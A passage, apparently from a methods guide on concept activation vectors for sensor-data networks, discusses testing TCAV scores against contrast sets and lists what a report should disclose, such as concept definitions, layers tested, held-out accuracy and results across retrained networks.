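where $N$ is one contrast set drawn from the pool. This guards against the run-to-run variation that Wenkmann and Garreau describe. But the pool, the concept examples, the layer and the network stay the same in every run, and the checks above are about those choices.

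In the invented valve example, testing with repeated draws of noise would confirm a TCAV score of 0 with very high significance, and testing with repeated draws of normal windows at the same load would confirm a score of 1. The brain recordings are a milder, real example, since delta waves were significant against random records but not against other frequency bands.

### What to disclose

A report of a CAV on sensor data should include:

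- the written definitions of the concept and of normal operation, with the source of both sets and everything excluded from them;
- the sample counts and window settings named at the end of the previous section, and where in the window the event occurs;
- the layers tested, the method for computing the vector, and whether only a linear layer follows;
- the accuracy on held-out episodes next to the range for shuffled labels;
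- the size and spread of the TCAV scores next to those from normal windows alone;
- the cosine with a vector from a second contrast set, and any changes of sign;
- the rival concepts tested, and the known ones left untested;
- the number of retrained networks and the result for each, including those that disagree.
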